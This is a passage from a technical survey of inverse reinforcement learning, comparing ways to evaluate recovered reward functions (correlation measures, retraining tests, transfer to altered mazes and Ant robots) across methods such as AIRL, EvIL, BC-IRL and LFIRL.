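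Gleave and colleagues tested episode totals too, as an alternative to EPIC, so the PointMaze rewards have scores of both kinds. They report distances, which convert to these correlations under the mixture:

| | Per transition, shaping removed | Per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison | 0.99 | >0.99 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| AIRL, state-action | −0.60 | −0.86 |
| Mirage | 0.68 | 0.94 |

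The state-only AIRL reward and Mirage both give episode totals that correlate with the known reward's totals at around 0.9, but new agents trained on them fail completely. Such a correlation is therefore weak evidence that a reward can train an agent.

An advantage of episode totals is that most of the shaping cancels, and the rest is harmless if all episodes start in the same state and run long enough. When starting points vary, however, the totals can make equivalent rewards look different. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that differ only by shaping, in a task where a point moves along a line from a random start. The episode totals gave a distance of 0.56 (a correlation of 0.37), while the EPIC distance was below 0.001, as it should be.

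Chen and colleagues mainly report imitation scores for PIRO, but they also compare reward functions on a 7 × 7 grid, where the known reward is minus the straight-line distance to a target. They show the recovered reward, which depends only on the state, next to the known one as shaded maps, and the two look very similar. The maps show all 49 squares, so there are no gaps in coverage, and a state-only reward leaves little room for shaping. But they compare the maps only by eye and the task is tiny, so the result doesn't show that PIRO recovers the known rewards for the robots in the main results.

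Some of the same researchers later used a stricter measure. In September, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, compared nine algorithms by the correlation between known and recovered rewards on individual state-action samples. Their own algorithm, LFIRL, had the highest average:

| | Range over six tasks | Average |
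|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.67 to 0.84 | 0.77 |
| AIRL | 0.44 to 0.77 | 0.66 |
| IQ-Learn | 0.34 to 0.65 | 0.53 |

IQ-Learn's 0.99 and 0.53 come from different tasks, so the drop isn't due to the measure alone. Still, none of the newer results show near-perfect recovery. LFIRL does somewhat better by rank correlation, averaging 0.85, though this measures only whether the two rewards put the samples in the same order.

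The paper doesn't specify where the samples come from or mention removing shaping, and the shaping matters a lot for LFIRL. The algorithm first learns how the soft Q-value changes with the action, using a diffusion model trained on the demonstrations. This determines Q only up to an unknown offset b(s) in each state. Adding b(s) to Q and V changes the implied reward by b(s) − γb(s′), which is potential shaping with −b as the potential. LFIRL mainly picks the offset that keeps the implied rewards small and sets Q to zero in states where the task has ended. This convention is reasonable, but the demonstrations provide no evidence for it. If the known reward follows a different convention, the correlation will be low even for a reward that is just as good. If the samples lie close to the demonstrations, there could be serious errors elsewhere despite a correlation of 0.77.

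The demonstrations also come from existing datasets, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that they can't verify which policies produced the robotic-manipulation data. The experts in these results may therefore not have been trained on the known reward.

### What a learned reward computes

The distance between a recovered reward and the known one measures how much they differ, but not what the recovered reward depends on. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tried to find this out by examining reward networks directly. They studied rewards rather than policies partly because a goal may be much simpler than the behavior that achieves it. For example, a passenger may know that a car is going to the airport without being able to predict the driver's turns.

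They recorded an expert's transitions and trained networks to predict the known reward from these labeled examples, which is a much easier problem than IRL. They expected this to give more accurate rewards than a complex algorithm working from human data, but still found networks that computed something quite different from the known reward.

In the first task, shown as an image of 11 × 11 pixels, an agent has to reach a goal block placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The known reward is 1 when the agent covers the block and 0 otherwise. To calculate it, a network would have to find the block in the image from before the step and check whether the agent is there in the image from after the step. Michaud and colleagues measured how strongly the network's output depended on each pixel and found that it depended little on the image from before the step. They guessed that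 the network was instead detecting whether a goal block was visible after the step, since the block disappears from view when the agent covers it.

They tested this with images that never occur in the task:

- With the goal block removed, the output was close to 1, though the agent had reached nothing.
- With a second goal block added, the output was close to 0 when the agent reached the first.
- With many goal blocks, the output was negative, though the agent had just reached one of them.

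On the transitions from the original task, this network's output closely matches the known reward, so a comparison restricted to that task would have shown almost no error.

Michaud and colleagues built a version of the task with goals in both corners, where the network's output was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. These values were wrong, but reaching a goal was still the best option, and despite the shortcut, new agents trained on this reward scored almost as well as agents trained on the known one. They point out that the reward would fail if the environment contained an object that deleted all the goal blocks, because an agent trained on it would go straight for that object.

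Michaud and colleagues found another shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where the network relied mainly on the score display. In Breakout, a network trained the same way relied on the ball instead, because the two games update their scores at different times. Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same step as the reward, so a network can detect a reward from the change in those pixels without being able to read the digits. Breakout updates the score one step later, too late to help. When they erased the score, the Breakout network's output stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became much noisier.

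They then trained PPO agents for 10 million steps, with and without the score on the screen:

| | Trained on the known reward | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360 | 142 |
| Breakout, score erased | 259 | 90 |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score erased | 934 | 540 |

In every case, agents trained on the learned rewards scored much lower than agents trained on the known reward. In Seaquest, agents trained on the learned reward reached 41 percent of the known-reward score with the score display visible and 58 percent with it erased, even though the reward network had relied on those pixels. Inspecting the pixels correctly showed that erasing them would change the network's output, but not how much the change would affect an agent.

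Michaud and colleagues trace this to a limitation of the inspection methods, which treat every change in output as equally important. For example, multiplying all rewards by a large number changes every output without affecting the agent's decisions. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change what the agent does, even though the outputs change little. They suggest EPIC as a starting point for inspection methods that can distinguish these cases. They also recommend removing the score from Atari games before testing any algorithm that learns rewards.

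## Training a new agent on the recovered reward

In a retraining test, a new agent learns from scratch on the frozen recovered reward. AIRL's rewards failed this test in PointMaze, where new agents scored around −30 while the generator policies scored around −5. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that a method should not be called "reward learning" if only its generator policy performs well, because it has learned a policy.

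### Why a reward can train one agent and fail the next

Suppose the expert runs at 2 meters per second and the generator at 2.2. A discriminator can tell them apart with the rule "slower is more like the expert", and a reward based on this rule correctly slows the generator down. If training stops here and a new agent trains from scratch on the frozen reward, it gets the highest reward for standing still.

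Earlier in training, when the generator could barely move, the discriminator must have used the opposite rule. But once the generator stops moving slowly, nothing preserves that rule in the network. The generator can already run without it, but a new agent needs the rule because it starts out as clumsy as the generator once was.

*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes the problem more generally. A discriminator is accurate on the behavior of the expert and the current policy, but its output elsewhere is often arbitrary. Its output also keeps changing as it trains. In one experiment, a simulated humanoid learned to walk with a GAIL-like method, and the experimenters stopped updating its policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples but kept training the discriminator. The rewards for the unchanging policy still varied widely, so the final reward depends partly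 on when training stops.

Modern algorithms have this problem because of a shortcut. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two families of IRL algorithms. *Dual* algorithms, such as the original maximum-entropy method, change the reward gradually and solve the full reinforcement learning problem again after each change. *Primal* algorithms, such as GAIL, fit the reward to the current policy, and in the theoretical version the policy then maximizes the average of all rewards so far. The theory therefore gives a guarantee for the policy, but not for the last reward on its own.

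*EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that a dual algorithm in effect runs a retraining test in every round. This takes a lot of interaction with the environment, so GAIL and AIRL improve the policy only slightly each round, but this removes the assurance that the final reward can train a new agent.

A better generator can even make the reward worse for training new agents. McKinney and colleagues found this on Half-Cheetah, using rewards learned from comparisons between clips of the agent's behavior during training. They raised the agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps without changing the number of comparisons. The agent's score under the known reward went up, but the scores of new agents trained on the frozen rewards went down. In the 8-million-step runs, most clips showed good running, so the reward network was trained on few examples of behavior between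 falling about and running well. IRL learns from demonstrations instead of comparisons, but its generators also make fewer beginners' mistakes as they improve.

### How EvIL repairs the reward

Sapora and colleagues tested retraining on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid. They trained experts with PPO for 50 million steps, gave the IRL algorithm 100 demonstrations and used discriminators that took only states as input. Their basic algorithm was GAIL with some standard stabilizing measures.

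New agents trained on its final reward did badly in all four environments. They ended with a negative score in Ant and stopped improving well short of the expert in the other three. Sapora and colleagues suspect that these agents were stuck and that more training wouldn't have helped.

Their improved version, IRL++, makes three main changes:

- The discriminator trains on trajectories from all past policies. (Fu and colleagues had kept the previous 20 iterations.)
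- Five discriminators train in parallel, each with its own policy, and the reward is their average. If one network gives a spuriously high reward to an unfamiliar state, the other four dilute it.
- From time to time, an untrained policy replaces the learner, with a probability that falls steadily during training. The discriminator then has to judge beginners again.

New agents trained on the IRL++ reward did much better, though learning was slow in Walker and Ant. For Ant, Sapora and colleagues also measured the correlation between the recovered and known rewards on states that the learner visited:

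| | One learner | Five learners |
|---|---|---|
| Basic IRL | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Basic IRL, larger reward network | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Basic IRL with all past trajectories | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Basic IRL with resets | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| IRL++ without resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| IRL++ | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The resets made the most difference. With five learners, adding resets to the basic algorithm produced almost all of the improvement, and removing resets from IRL++ lost most of it. The larger network did worse than the standard one, so the basic algorithm didn't fail for lack of capacity.

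Other methods pass the retraining test without these repairs. *f-IRL* reports new SAC agents trained to convergence on rewards learned from a single demonstration. As a share of the expert's return, they scored:

| | Hopper | Walker | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| f-IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

Half-Cheetah episodes never end early, so at least those two scores can't be due to how episodes end. AIRL got −0.03 on Half-Cheetah, but its generator had reached only 0.19, so there was little performance to transfer to a new agent.

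The f-IRL algorithm also trains a discriminator, but uses it only to calculate corrections to a separate reward function. The corrections stop once the learner matches the expert, but the reward function keeps the earlier ones, whereas GAIL's reward is just the latest correction. This difference probably explains much of the gap between these results and those of the basic algorithm in EvIL, although the experiments also differ in the number of demonstrations and the reinforcement learning algorithm.

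### Evolving a shaping term

A correct reward can still be slow to learn from. IRL algorithms search for a reward that gives the expert a higher total reward than the learner. Potential shaping doesn't change that difference, so the algorithms don't favor rewards that are easy to optimize.

In theory, the best potential is the value function of the optimal policy. With deterministic dynamics, the shaped reward then equals the advantage, so an agent can choose correctly by looking one step ahead. But nobody knows the optimal value function of a simulated robot. Sapora and colleagues therefore search for a useful potential directly, using an evolution strategy:

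1. Make 64 copies of a potential network and add different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Train a new policy with each copy, on the IRL++ reward plus the shaping term, and record the area under its learning curve. A policy that learns faster gets a larger area.
3. Move the original weights toward the noise that produced larger areas, and repeat for 300 generations.

The learning curves use the recovered reward because the known reward is hidden. The shaping terms sum to zero over each episode, so a potential can't gain an advantage simply by increasing the total reward.

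EvIL combines IRL++ with this shaping term. New agents trained on its reward matched or exceeded the expert in Hopper and Humanoid, and in Ant they scored thousands of points more than agents trained on the basic algorithm's reward. The search requires 19,200 training runs (64 copies over 300 generations), although in Hopper and Walker each run covered only the first 20 percent of normal training. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that this makes sense only when the simulator takes little compute to run, so that many simulated runs can reduce later interaction with a real robot.

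They also tried the expert's own value estimate as the potential, which a user with only demonstrations wouldn't have. It helped in Ant but hurt in Hopper, Walker and Humanoid. Their explanation is that the estimate is accurate only in states the expert visits, and early in training a new agent mostly visits other states.

In those three environments, the shaping lowered the new agents' scores by making the reward harder to learn from, though no less correct. A low score in any retraining test therefore doesn't by itself show that the recovered reward is wrong.

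### BC-IRL and unfamiliar starting points

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to the maximum-entropy objective. This objective raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the learner goes. That is enough for imitation, but nothing in it makes the reward rise steadily toward the goal where the expert never went.

Their alternative judges a reward by the policy it produces. Each round has three steps:

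1. PPO updates the policy on the current reward.
2. The algorithm measures the behavior-cloning error, which is the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's actions in the demonstrated states.
3. It works out how a small change in the reward would have changed the policy update, and therefore the error, and adjusts the reward to reduce the error.

Step 3 uses the chain rule, dL/dψ = dL/dθ × dθ/dψ, where L is the error, ψ are the reward's parameters and θ are the policy's parameters after the update. Computing dθ/dψ requires differentiating through the policy update. This is possible for PPO but not for SAC, whose policy update uses value estimates instead of the reward itself.

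The policy explores as it trains, so the reward has to guide it in states that appear in no demonstration. But each round continues training the same policy, so the algorithm never directly tests whether the reward can train an agent from scratch.

Szot and colleagues first used a task in which a point moves on a flat surface, with four demonstrations that lead from the corners to a goal in the center. AIRL recovered a reward shaped like an X, high along the four demonstrated paths and uniformly low between them, while BC-IRL's reward was shaped like a bowl centered on the goal. Szot and colleagues then trained new agents on these rewards for 5 million steps, from the original starting points and from new ones. The table gives the agents' squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode, averaged over three seeds. Guided cost learning is an older method that estimates the maximum-entropy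 objective from samples, and exact maximum entropy computes it on a grid.

| | Generator policy | New agent, same starts | New agent, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| Exact maximum entropy | – | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Guided cost learning has the best generator, but new agents trained on its recovered reward perform worst. AIRL, which failed badly in PointMaze, passes the ordinary retraining test here and has trouble only with the new starts. Its result with those starts is also inconsistent, at 0.53 with a standard error of 0.78.

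The second task was a seven-joint robot arm that had to reach a goal in space. The demonstrations covered goals inside a cube with sides of 0.2 meters, and the tests used larger cubes. Success rates were:

| Side of the cube | New agent, BC-IRL reward | New agent, AIRL reward | AIRL's generator policy | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0.40 m | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
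| 0.55 m | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The middle row is good evidence that learning a reward is useful. A new agent trained on AIRL's reward reached 94 percent of the goals, while the policy trained alongside that reward reached only 57 percent. In the largest cube, AIRL lost this advantage, and more data didn't restore it, since its new agents succeeded about as often with 5 demonstrations as with 100.

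New agents trained on BC-IRL's reward can also do much worse than its generator. In a version of the point task with an obstacle, the generator ended at a squared distance of 0.08 from the goal, but new agents ended at 0.62 when they started from the same positions and 0.79 when they started from new ones. Exact maximum entropy got 0.83 with the new starting positions, which is about the same given the large variation between BC-IRL's runs.

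### A wrong reward or a hard one

A new agent can fail because the recovered reward favors the wrong behavior, or because it favors the right behavior and the agent never finds it. Szot and colleagues show the second case clearly in the obstacle task, where they also trained agents on two handwritten rewards. One gave reward only for reaching the goal, and agents trained on it got no closer. The other gave reward for every reduction in distance, and agents trained on it did better than those trained on BC-IRL's reward. Both handwritten rewards have the right goal, but an untrained agent can learn which way to move only from the second.

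Swamy and colleagues prove that in some environments, training an agent on the recovered reward takes on the order of |A|ᵀ interactions, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the episode length. With two actions and 50 steps, that is about 10¹⁵ interactions, too many to run in practice.

The new agent's score under the known reward can't separate the two explanations, because it is low in both cases. The most useful extra measurement is its score under the *recovered* reward, compared with the score that the expert's demonstrations get from the same frozen function:

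- If the new agent collects at least as much recovered reward as the expert but little known reward, the recovered reward is wrong. The agent that stands still because "slower is better" is such a case.
- If it collects less recovered reward than the expert, training has failed to find behavior that the reward prefers. The reward may be wrong too, but this run can't show it.

This takes no extra training, and I would expect it in every paper that reports a retraining failure.

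In a small environment, the experimenter can skip training and compute the best policy for the recovered reward exactly, which rules out the second explanation. McKinney and colleagues did this with two rooms joined by a narrow doorway, where the known reward is given for staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely left that room, so the reward networks had little data from outside it, and some gave an outside state a higher reward than any state inside. The best policy for such a recovered reward got almost none of the known reward. Averaging five networks removed these failures and left the original agents' scores unchanged, so only the retraining test could detect the improvement.

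Longer training can also show whether a new agent did poorly because of the reward or because it had too little training. When Szot and colleagues trained new agents on AIRL's X-shaped reward for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, the agents' squared distance to the goal when they began from the new starts fell to 0.08, the same as the generator's. The reward had the right goal, and the flat areas between the arms of the X only slowed learning.

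EvIL's agents probably had both problems. In Ant, the changes in IRL++ raised the correlation with the known reward from 0.14 to 0.67 and produced better agents, which suggests that the basic reward was wrong. The raw correlation is imperfect evidence, because harmless shaping can lower it too. The evolved shaping term then improved the agents further without changing the optimal policy, so the IRL++ reward must also have been hard to optimize.

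### Retraining in recent work

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) represents the reward as a Python program. A language model writes the program and repeatedly revises it to separate expert states from others. PPO agents trained with these programs scored 5,707 and 6,085 on Ant, depending on the language model, compared with 6,239 for PPO on the known reward. When a program separates the states well but produces poor agents, the language model rewrites it so that the reward rises steadily along the expert's trajectories, on the assumption that the reward was badly shaped. Comparing scores under the recovered reward would test that assumption.

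LFIRL, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, doesn't use a generator. It trains each of its components once, in sequence, from the demonstrations alone, so the reward can't become specialized to a policy that trains alongside it.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed handwritten reward and learns a correction from preferences. New agents with different random seeds performed almost optimally on the repaired rewards in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic policy. The paper still recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair, because a reward may become unreliable when an agent optimizes it for longer.

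New agents can also be trained on rewards recovered from human experts, whose true reward is unknown, but the results are harder to interpret. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. New PPO agents trained on a frozen AIRL reward reached their destinations in 59 percent of episodes, more often than agents trained on a simpler linear reward. But the linear reward produced the most realistic routes, and the routes derived from the AIRL reward were 12 to 14 times too long.

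## Using the recovered reward under changed dynamics

Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to pass transfer tests, and in their experiments it mostly did. Other groups later got much worse results with AIRL, and they disagree about the cause.

### The moved wall and the disabled legs

Fu and colleagues learned each reward in the original environment and used TRPO to train a new policy on it in the altered one. They did this with AIRL and with GAN-GCL, the older method that classifies whole trajectories. From GAIL they transferred only the finished policy, without further training. They also trained an agent in the altered environment on the known reward. The scores are averages over five runs:

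| Method | Reward depends on | Maze, wall moved | Ant, two front legs disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, transferred policy | – | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the known reward | – | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The two AIRL rows are the clearest evidence because they differ only in whether the reward can depend on the action. Removing the action from the reward raised the score from −31.2 to −8.82 in the maze and from −41.4 to 130.3 on the Ant. In the maze, the state-action reward did no better than GAIL's old policy, as the theory predicts. Removing the action did not help GAN-GCL, which had learned poorly even in the original environments and so had no good reward to transfer.

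On a scale where GAIL's transferred policy scores 0 and the known reward scores 1, state-only AIRL scores 0.98 in the maze and 0.51 on the Ant. On the Ant, the agent trained on AIRL's reward learned to crawl while every alternative failed to move forward, so the reward must have captured something about the goal. But the agent trained on the known reward scored more than twice as much before rescaling.

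Fu and colleagues don't explain this shortfall or report how much the runs varied. If a failed run scores about −41 and a successful one about 316, two successes in five would average about 101 and three would average about 173. So a score of 130.3 could mean that about half the runs succeeded or that every run partly succeeded. They also don't report how well a new agent trained on the same reward performs with all four legs working. Without that score, we can't tell how much of the loss comes from the disabled legs and how much from retraining.

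The state-only restriction may itself lower the agent's score on the known reward. In the standard Ant, sending full-strength commands to the four motors of two disabled legs would lose 2 points per step and hardly move the robot. An agent trained on the known reward can learn not to use these motors, but a state-only reward doesn't penalize the commands, and an entropy bonus even encourages random ones. This experiment used a modified Ant, so the actual penalty may be different.

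### A reward that failed before the wall moved

Gleave and colleagues also tested their PointMaze rewards, including Mirage with its false goal, in a maze with the wall moved. The table sets the new scores beside those from the original maze:

| Reward | Original maze | Altered maze | 95% interval, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known reward | −5.19 | −6.59 | −7.14 to −5.82 |
| Regression | −5.47 | −6.30 | −6.83 to −5.63 |
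| Preference comparison | −5.57 | −5.04 | −5.22 to −4.88 |
| AIRL, state-only | −27.3 | −22.7 | −22.8 to −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | −30.7 | −29.0 | −29.8 to −28.0 |
| Mirage | −30.4 | −29.1 | −31.4 to −26.2 |

State-only AIRL scored −22.7 in the altered maze, against −6.59 for the known reward. Fu and colleagues reported −8.82 against −8.45, so the two papers conflict. The moved wall did not cause the failure, because new agents trained on the same reward had already scored −27.3 in the original maze, slightly worse than after the change. Since the reward failed this retraining test, its transfer score is weak evidence of whether it depends on the old dynamics.

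Agents trained on the preference-comparison reward scored higher in the altered maze than agents trained on the known reward, and the intervals don't overlap. The maze therefore wasn't too hard for a learned reward. The preference-comparison reward was probably easier to learn from than the known one.

The two AIRL experiments differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | Fu and colleagues | Gleave and colleagues |
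|---|---|---|
| Form of the recovered reward | linear function | neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units |
| Policy training | TRPO | PPO |
| Learner behavior given to the discriminator | current and previous 20 iterations | no earlier iterations mentioned |
| Choice of settings | search over many combinations | library defaults, with longer training |
| Score | average of five runs | nine agents trained on one reward, from the best of five AIRL runs |

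The form of the reward may matter most. A reward that is linear in the point's position slopes the same way everywhere, so the slope learned along the expert's route also applies on the other side of the maze. A neural network can output almost anything in places that neither the expert nor the learner visits. A linear reward can't represent a goal in the middle of an open area, but it works if the goal lies toward one side. It also suits the Ant, whose observations normally include its forward speed.

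If this is the explanation, AIRL's best-known result depends partly on choosing a simple form of reward function that happened to fit both tasks. Someone who doesn't know the reward would have to guess that this form is enough.

The samples from earlier iterations may have helped too, since Fu and colleagues added them to reduce this kind of failure.

The score of −22.7 also describes only one recovered reward. The interval is narrow because nine agents got nearly the same score on this reward, so we can't infer from it that AIRL would produce equally bad rewards in other runs. Neither paper changes these settings one at a time, so the conflict remains unresolved. Still, the −22.7 result shows that AIRL can fail this test with ordinary settings even when its imitation looks fine.

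### Rival methods on the maze and the Ant

Many later algorithms try to improve on AIRL's transfer or to reduce the amount of interaction it needs. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review several of them:

- Arnob's off-policy AIRL, from 2020, trains the learner with SAC instead of TRPO. SAC is *off-policy*, meaning that it stores transitions from earlier policies and learns from them repeatedly. TRPO and PPO are *on-policy* and collect new data for each round of updates.
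- OPIRL, published by Hoshino and others in 2022, also learns off-policy. It combines AIRL with matching the expert's distribution of behavior, and its developers report that it generalizes to unseen environments.
- Receding-horizon IRL, published by Xu, Gao and Hsu in 2022, learns a cost that depends only on the state. They designed it for noisy systems with many dimensions and unknown dynamics.
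- f-IRL, from 2020, updates a stationary reward with an exact formula for how the reward's parameters affect the difference between the learner's and the expert's state distributions.

Zhang and colleagues note that the papers on off-policy AIRL, OPIRL and receding-horizon IRL all report poor transfer for AIRL in some settings. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, points out that these comparisons include versions of AIRL that learn with SAC. If SAC makes AIRL's reward worse, the comparisons underestimate how well AIRL can transfer.

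*oIRL* (2020) changes the reward instead of the optimizer. It divides a task into *options*, which are sub-policies that run for several steps before handing over to another. A higher-level policy chooses the next option. Each option ω has its own policy π_ω, reward and discriminator:

D_ω(s, a) = exp f_ω(s, a) / (exp f_ω(s, a) + π_ω(a|s)).

This is AIRL's formula with a separate function f_ω for each option. The idea is that a complex task may combine several goals, and a single reward for all of them tends to overgeneralize. *oIRL* reports improvements on various transfer tasks.

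Transfer results are harder to interpret when the algorithm learns options with separate rewards. If it recovers a single state-only reward, the new agent takes only that reward from the old environment. With several rewards, the agent also needs a way to choose among them, which the algorithm learns under the old dynamics. If the new agent reuses the higher-level policy or the sub-policies, part of its score may come from transferred behavior rather than from the rewards.

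### Learning the reward with PPO and retraining with SAC

Both papers by Zhang's group defend AIRL with the same proposal: use PPO to learn the reward in the original environment, then use SAC to train the new agent in the altered one. They test it on five pairs of environments:

| Reward learned in | New agent trained in |
|---|---|
| maze with the wall on one side | maze with the wall on the other side |
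| maze with the wall on one side | a more complicated maze, PointMaze-Multi |
| another complicated maze, PointMaze-Double | PointMaze-Multi |
| Ant | Ant with disabled legs |
| Ant | Ant with legs twice as long |

They tried all four combinations of PPO and SAC and compared them with OPIRL, a behavior-cloning policy transferred without retraining, a random policy, and a SAC agent trained on the known reward. They used five random seeds and report the results as learning curves. In words, the four combinations did as follows:

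| | New agent trained with PPO | New agent trained with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned with PPO | among the best when the wall changes sides, behind SAC on the other pairs | close to the known reward on all five pairs |
| Reward learned with SAC | poor | poor |

The top row shows how much a transfer score depends on the algorithm that trains the new agent. Both cells use rewards learned in the same way, yet PPO scores lower than SAC on four pairs. With PPO alone, those low scores would have looked like the result of bad rewards. A similar problem may have affected the Ant result of Fu and colleagues, who retrained with TRPO, another on-policy method. The choice of algorithm can't fully explain that result, though, because TRPO reached 315.5 on the known reward. AIRL's reward would also have to be harder to optimize.

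The bottom row shows that a reward learned with SAC still transfers poorly when the new agent uses a better optimizer. This is more surprising, because SAC improves imitation. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that AIRL with SAC learned faster and scored higher than AIRL with PPO on four simulated robots. The paper argues that a good policy can't come from a bad reward, so ensuring a good policy is enough. Its own transfer results contradict this, because AIRL with SAC imitates better but learns a reward that transfers worse.

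The two pairs that end in PointMaze-Multi also test whether the reward depends on the maze in which the algorithm learned it. If it did, changing that maze should change the new agent's score. The score changed little, which is good evidence that the rewards learned with PPO encode the goal rather than the route.

The researchers also tested whether their results depended on when they stopped training. They treated the reward as learned after 4 million steps in the maze and 9 million on the Ant. New agents did well with the final checkpoint and with five random checkpoints from the million steps after that point. The results also held with demonstration sets of 10,000 and 1 million steps. These checks show that the reward is stable late in training, but checkpoints from one run don't measure how much separate runs differ.

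The defense doesn't explain the result of Gleave and colleagues, who used PPO for both stages, which worked well in Zhang's experiments when the wall changed sides. But Gleave and colleagues trained AIRL for only 1 million steps, a quarter of what Zhang's group considers necessary in the maze. The reward may have needed more training, even though the generator had already learned to imitate the expert.

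It is also unclear which reward these agents trained on. The theory concerns AIRL's state-only term g, but the algorithm printed in both papers transfers log D − log(1 − D). This reward equals f − log π, where π is the old learner's policy, and it is zero for every transition in the original environment if training succeeds completely.

In the two-door example, with the advantage in place of log π, such a reward is 0 for either door in the original layout. After the swap, it is 9 for the left door, which now leads to room G, and −9 for the right one. The agent chooses correctly, but the reward guides it only where the dynamics have changed. In a maze, the reward would be zero except near the moved walls, even on the way to the goal. The strong results therefore suggest that the code used g after all, or that the discriminator was still far from its ideal form.

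### Is SAC's entropy bonus to blame?

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* blames the entropy bonus that SAC adds to the reward. Its main theorem assumes an expert that maximizes a state-only known reward r without any such bonus. The expert's Q-values then satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)].

The SAC learner receives a bonus with weight α. Its Q-values for the recovered reward r′ therefore satisfy

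Q′(s, a) = r′(s) + γ E[Q′(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)].

The theorem then assumes that the learner reproduces the expert's policy π and that the two sets of Q-values differ only by some function b of the state, so that Q′ = Q − b(s). Solving for the recovered reward gives

r′(s) = r(s) + γ E[b(s′)] − b(s) + γα E[log π(a′|s′)].

The terms with b are ordinary shaping, which the state-only restriction removes in a suitable environment. The last term is the problem because it depends on the old dynamics through the expert's policy. It equals −γα times that policy's expected entropy in the next state.

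For example, suppose the expert chooses between two actions with equal probability in the next state, so the entropy there is 0.69. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the learner will collect a bonus of 0.069 in that state, and the recovered reward one step earlier is lower by 0.068 to cancel it. If the dynamics change, the learner may collect its bonuses elsewhere, but the corrections in the recovered reward stay in the same places.

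This algebra is correct, but the harmful term appears only because the expert and the learner follow different equations. If the expert also maximizes an entropy bonus with weight α, as maximum-entropy IRL assumes, −α log π appears in both equations and cancels. This leaves the known reward plus shaping, so SAC causes no harm.

The weights don't even have to be equal. Suppose the expert's weight is α_E and the learner's is α. The learner then has the same policy as the expert if

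Q′(s, a) = (α/α_E) Q(s, a) − b(s),

and the recovered reward is α/α_E times the known reward, plus shaping. For example, a learner with twice the expert's weight recovers rewards that are twice as large. This changes the scale of the reward but doesn't tie it to the old dynamics.

The same reasoning can count against PPO. If the expert has an entropy bonus and the learner doesn't, the extra term returns with the opposite sign, and this time the learner without the bonus recovers the entangled reward. In the paper's imitation tests, the experts were trained with SAC. If the experts in the transfer tests were too, the theorem's reasoning would imply that SAC is the better choice for learning the reward, but PPO did better in the experiments.

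The theorem's assumptions also conflict with each other. An expert without an entropy bonus randomizes only between equally good actions, so if each state has a single best action, its entropy is zero and the extra term disappears. But a SAC learner with finite rewards gives every action a nonzero probability, so it can't reproduce such an expert exactly.

A better argument against SAC's entropy bonus follows from AIRL's formula. AIRL's learner maximizes f − log π, which already contains an entropy bonus with weight 1, even when the learner is PPO. SAC adds a second bonus. If the learner matched the expert perfectly, D would be 0.5 and AIRL's reward would be zero everywhere, but SAC's bonus would still push the learner to act more randomly. The match could not last, and the discriminator would have to keep compensating. If the weight α on SAC's bonus is small, though, this should distort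 the reward only slightly.

Fu and colleagues' results also make it unlikely that an entropy bonus alone ruins transfer. They used a higher entropy weight in the maze than on the Ant, yet the maze reward transferred almost perfectly.

### Is it the reuse of old data?

Zhang and colleagues use a condition on the rank of the transition matrix to argue that the reward can be recovered in most large environments. They conclude that the optimizer is at fault, but they now blame the variance caused by learning from old data, not entropy.

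The argument uses *importance sampling*, a way to correct for data that a different policy collected. It multiplies each update by the ratio

ρ = π(a|s) / π_old(a|s),

where π_old is the policy that collected the data. Suppose the old policy chose each of two actions half the time, while the current one chooses them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. They average to 1 under the old policy, so the correction introduces no bias, but their variance is 0.36. An on-policy method uses its own data, so its ratio is always 1 and its variance is 0. Zhang and colleagues derive that the extra variance carries over to the updates of the Q-function, and argue that this makes training too unstable for accurate reward recovery.

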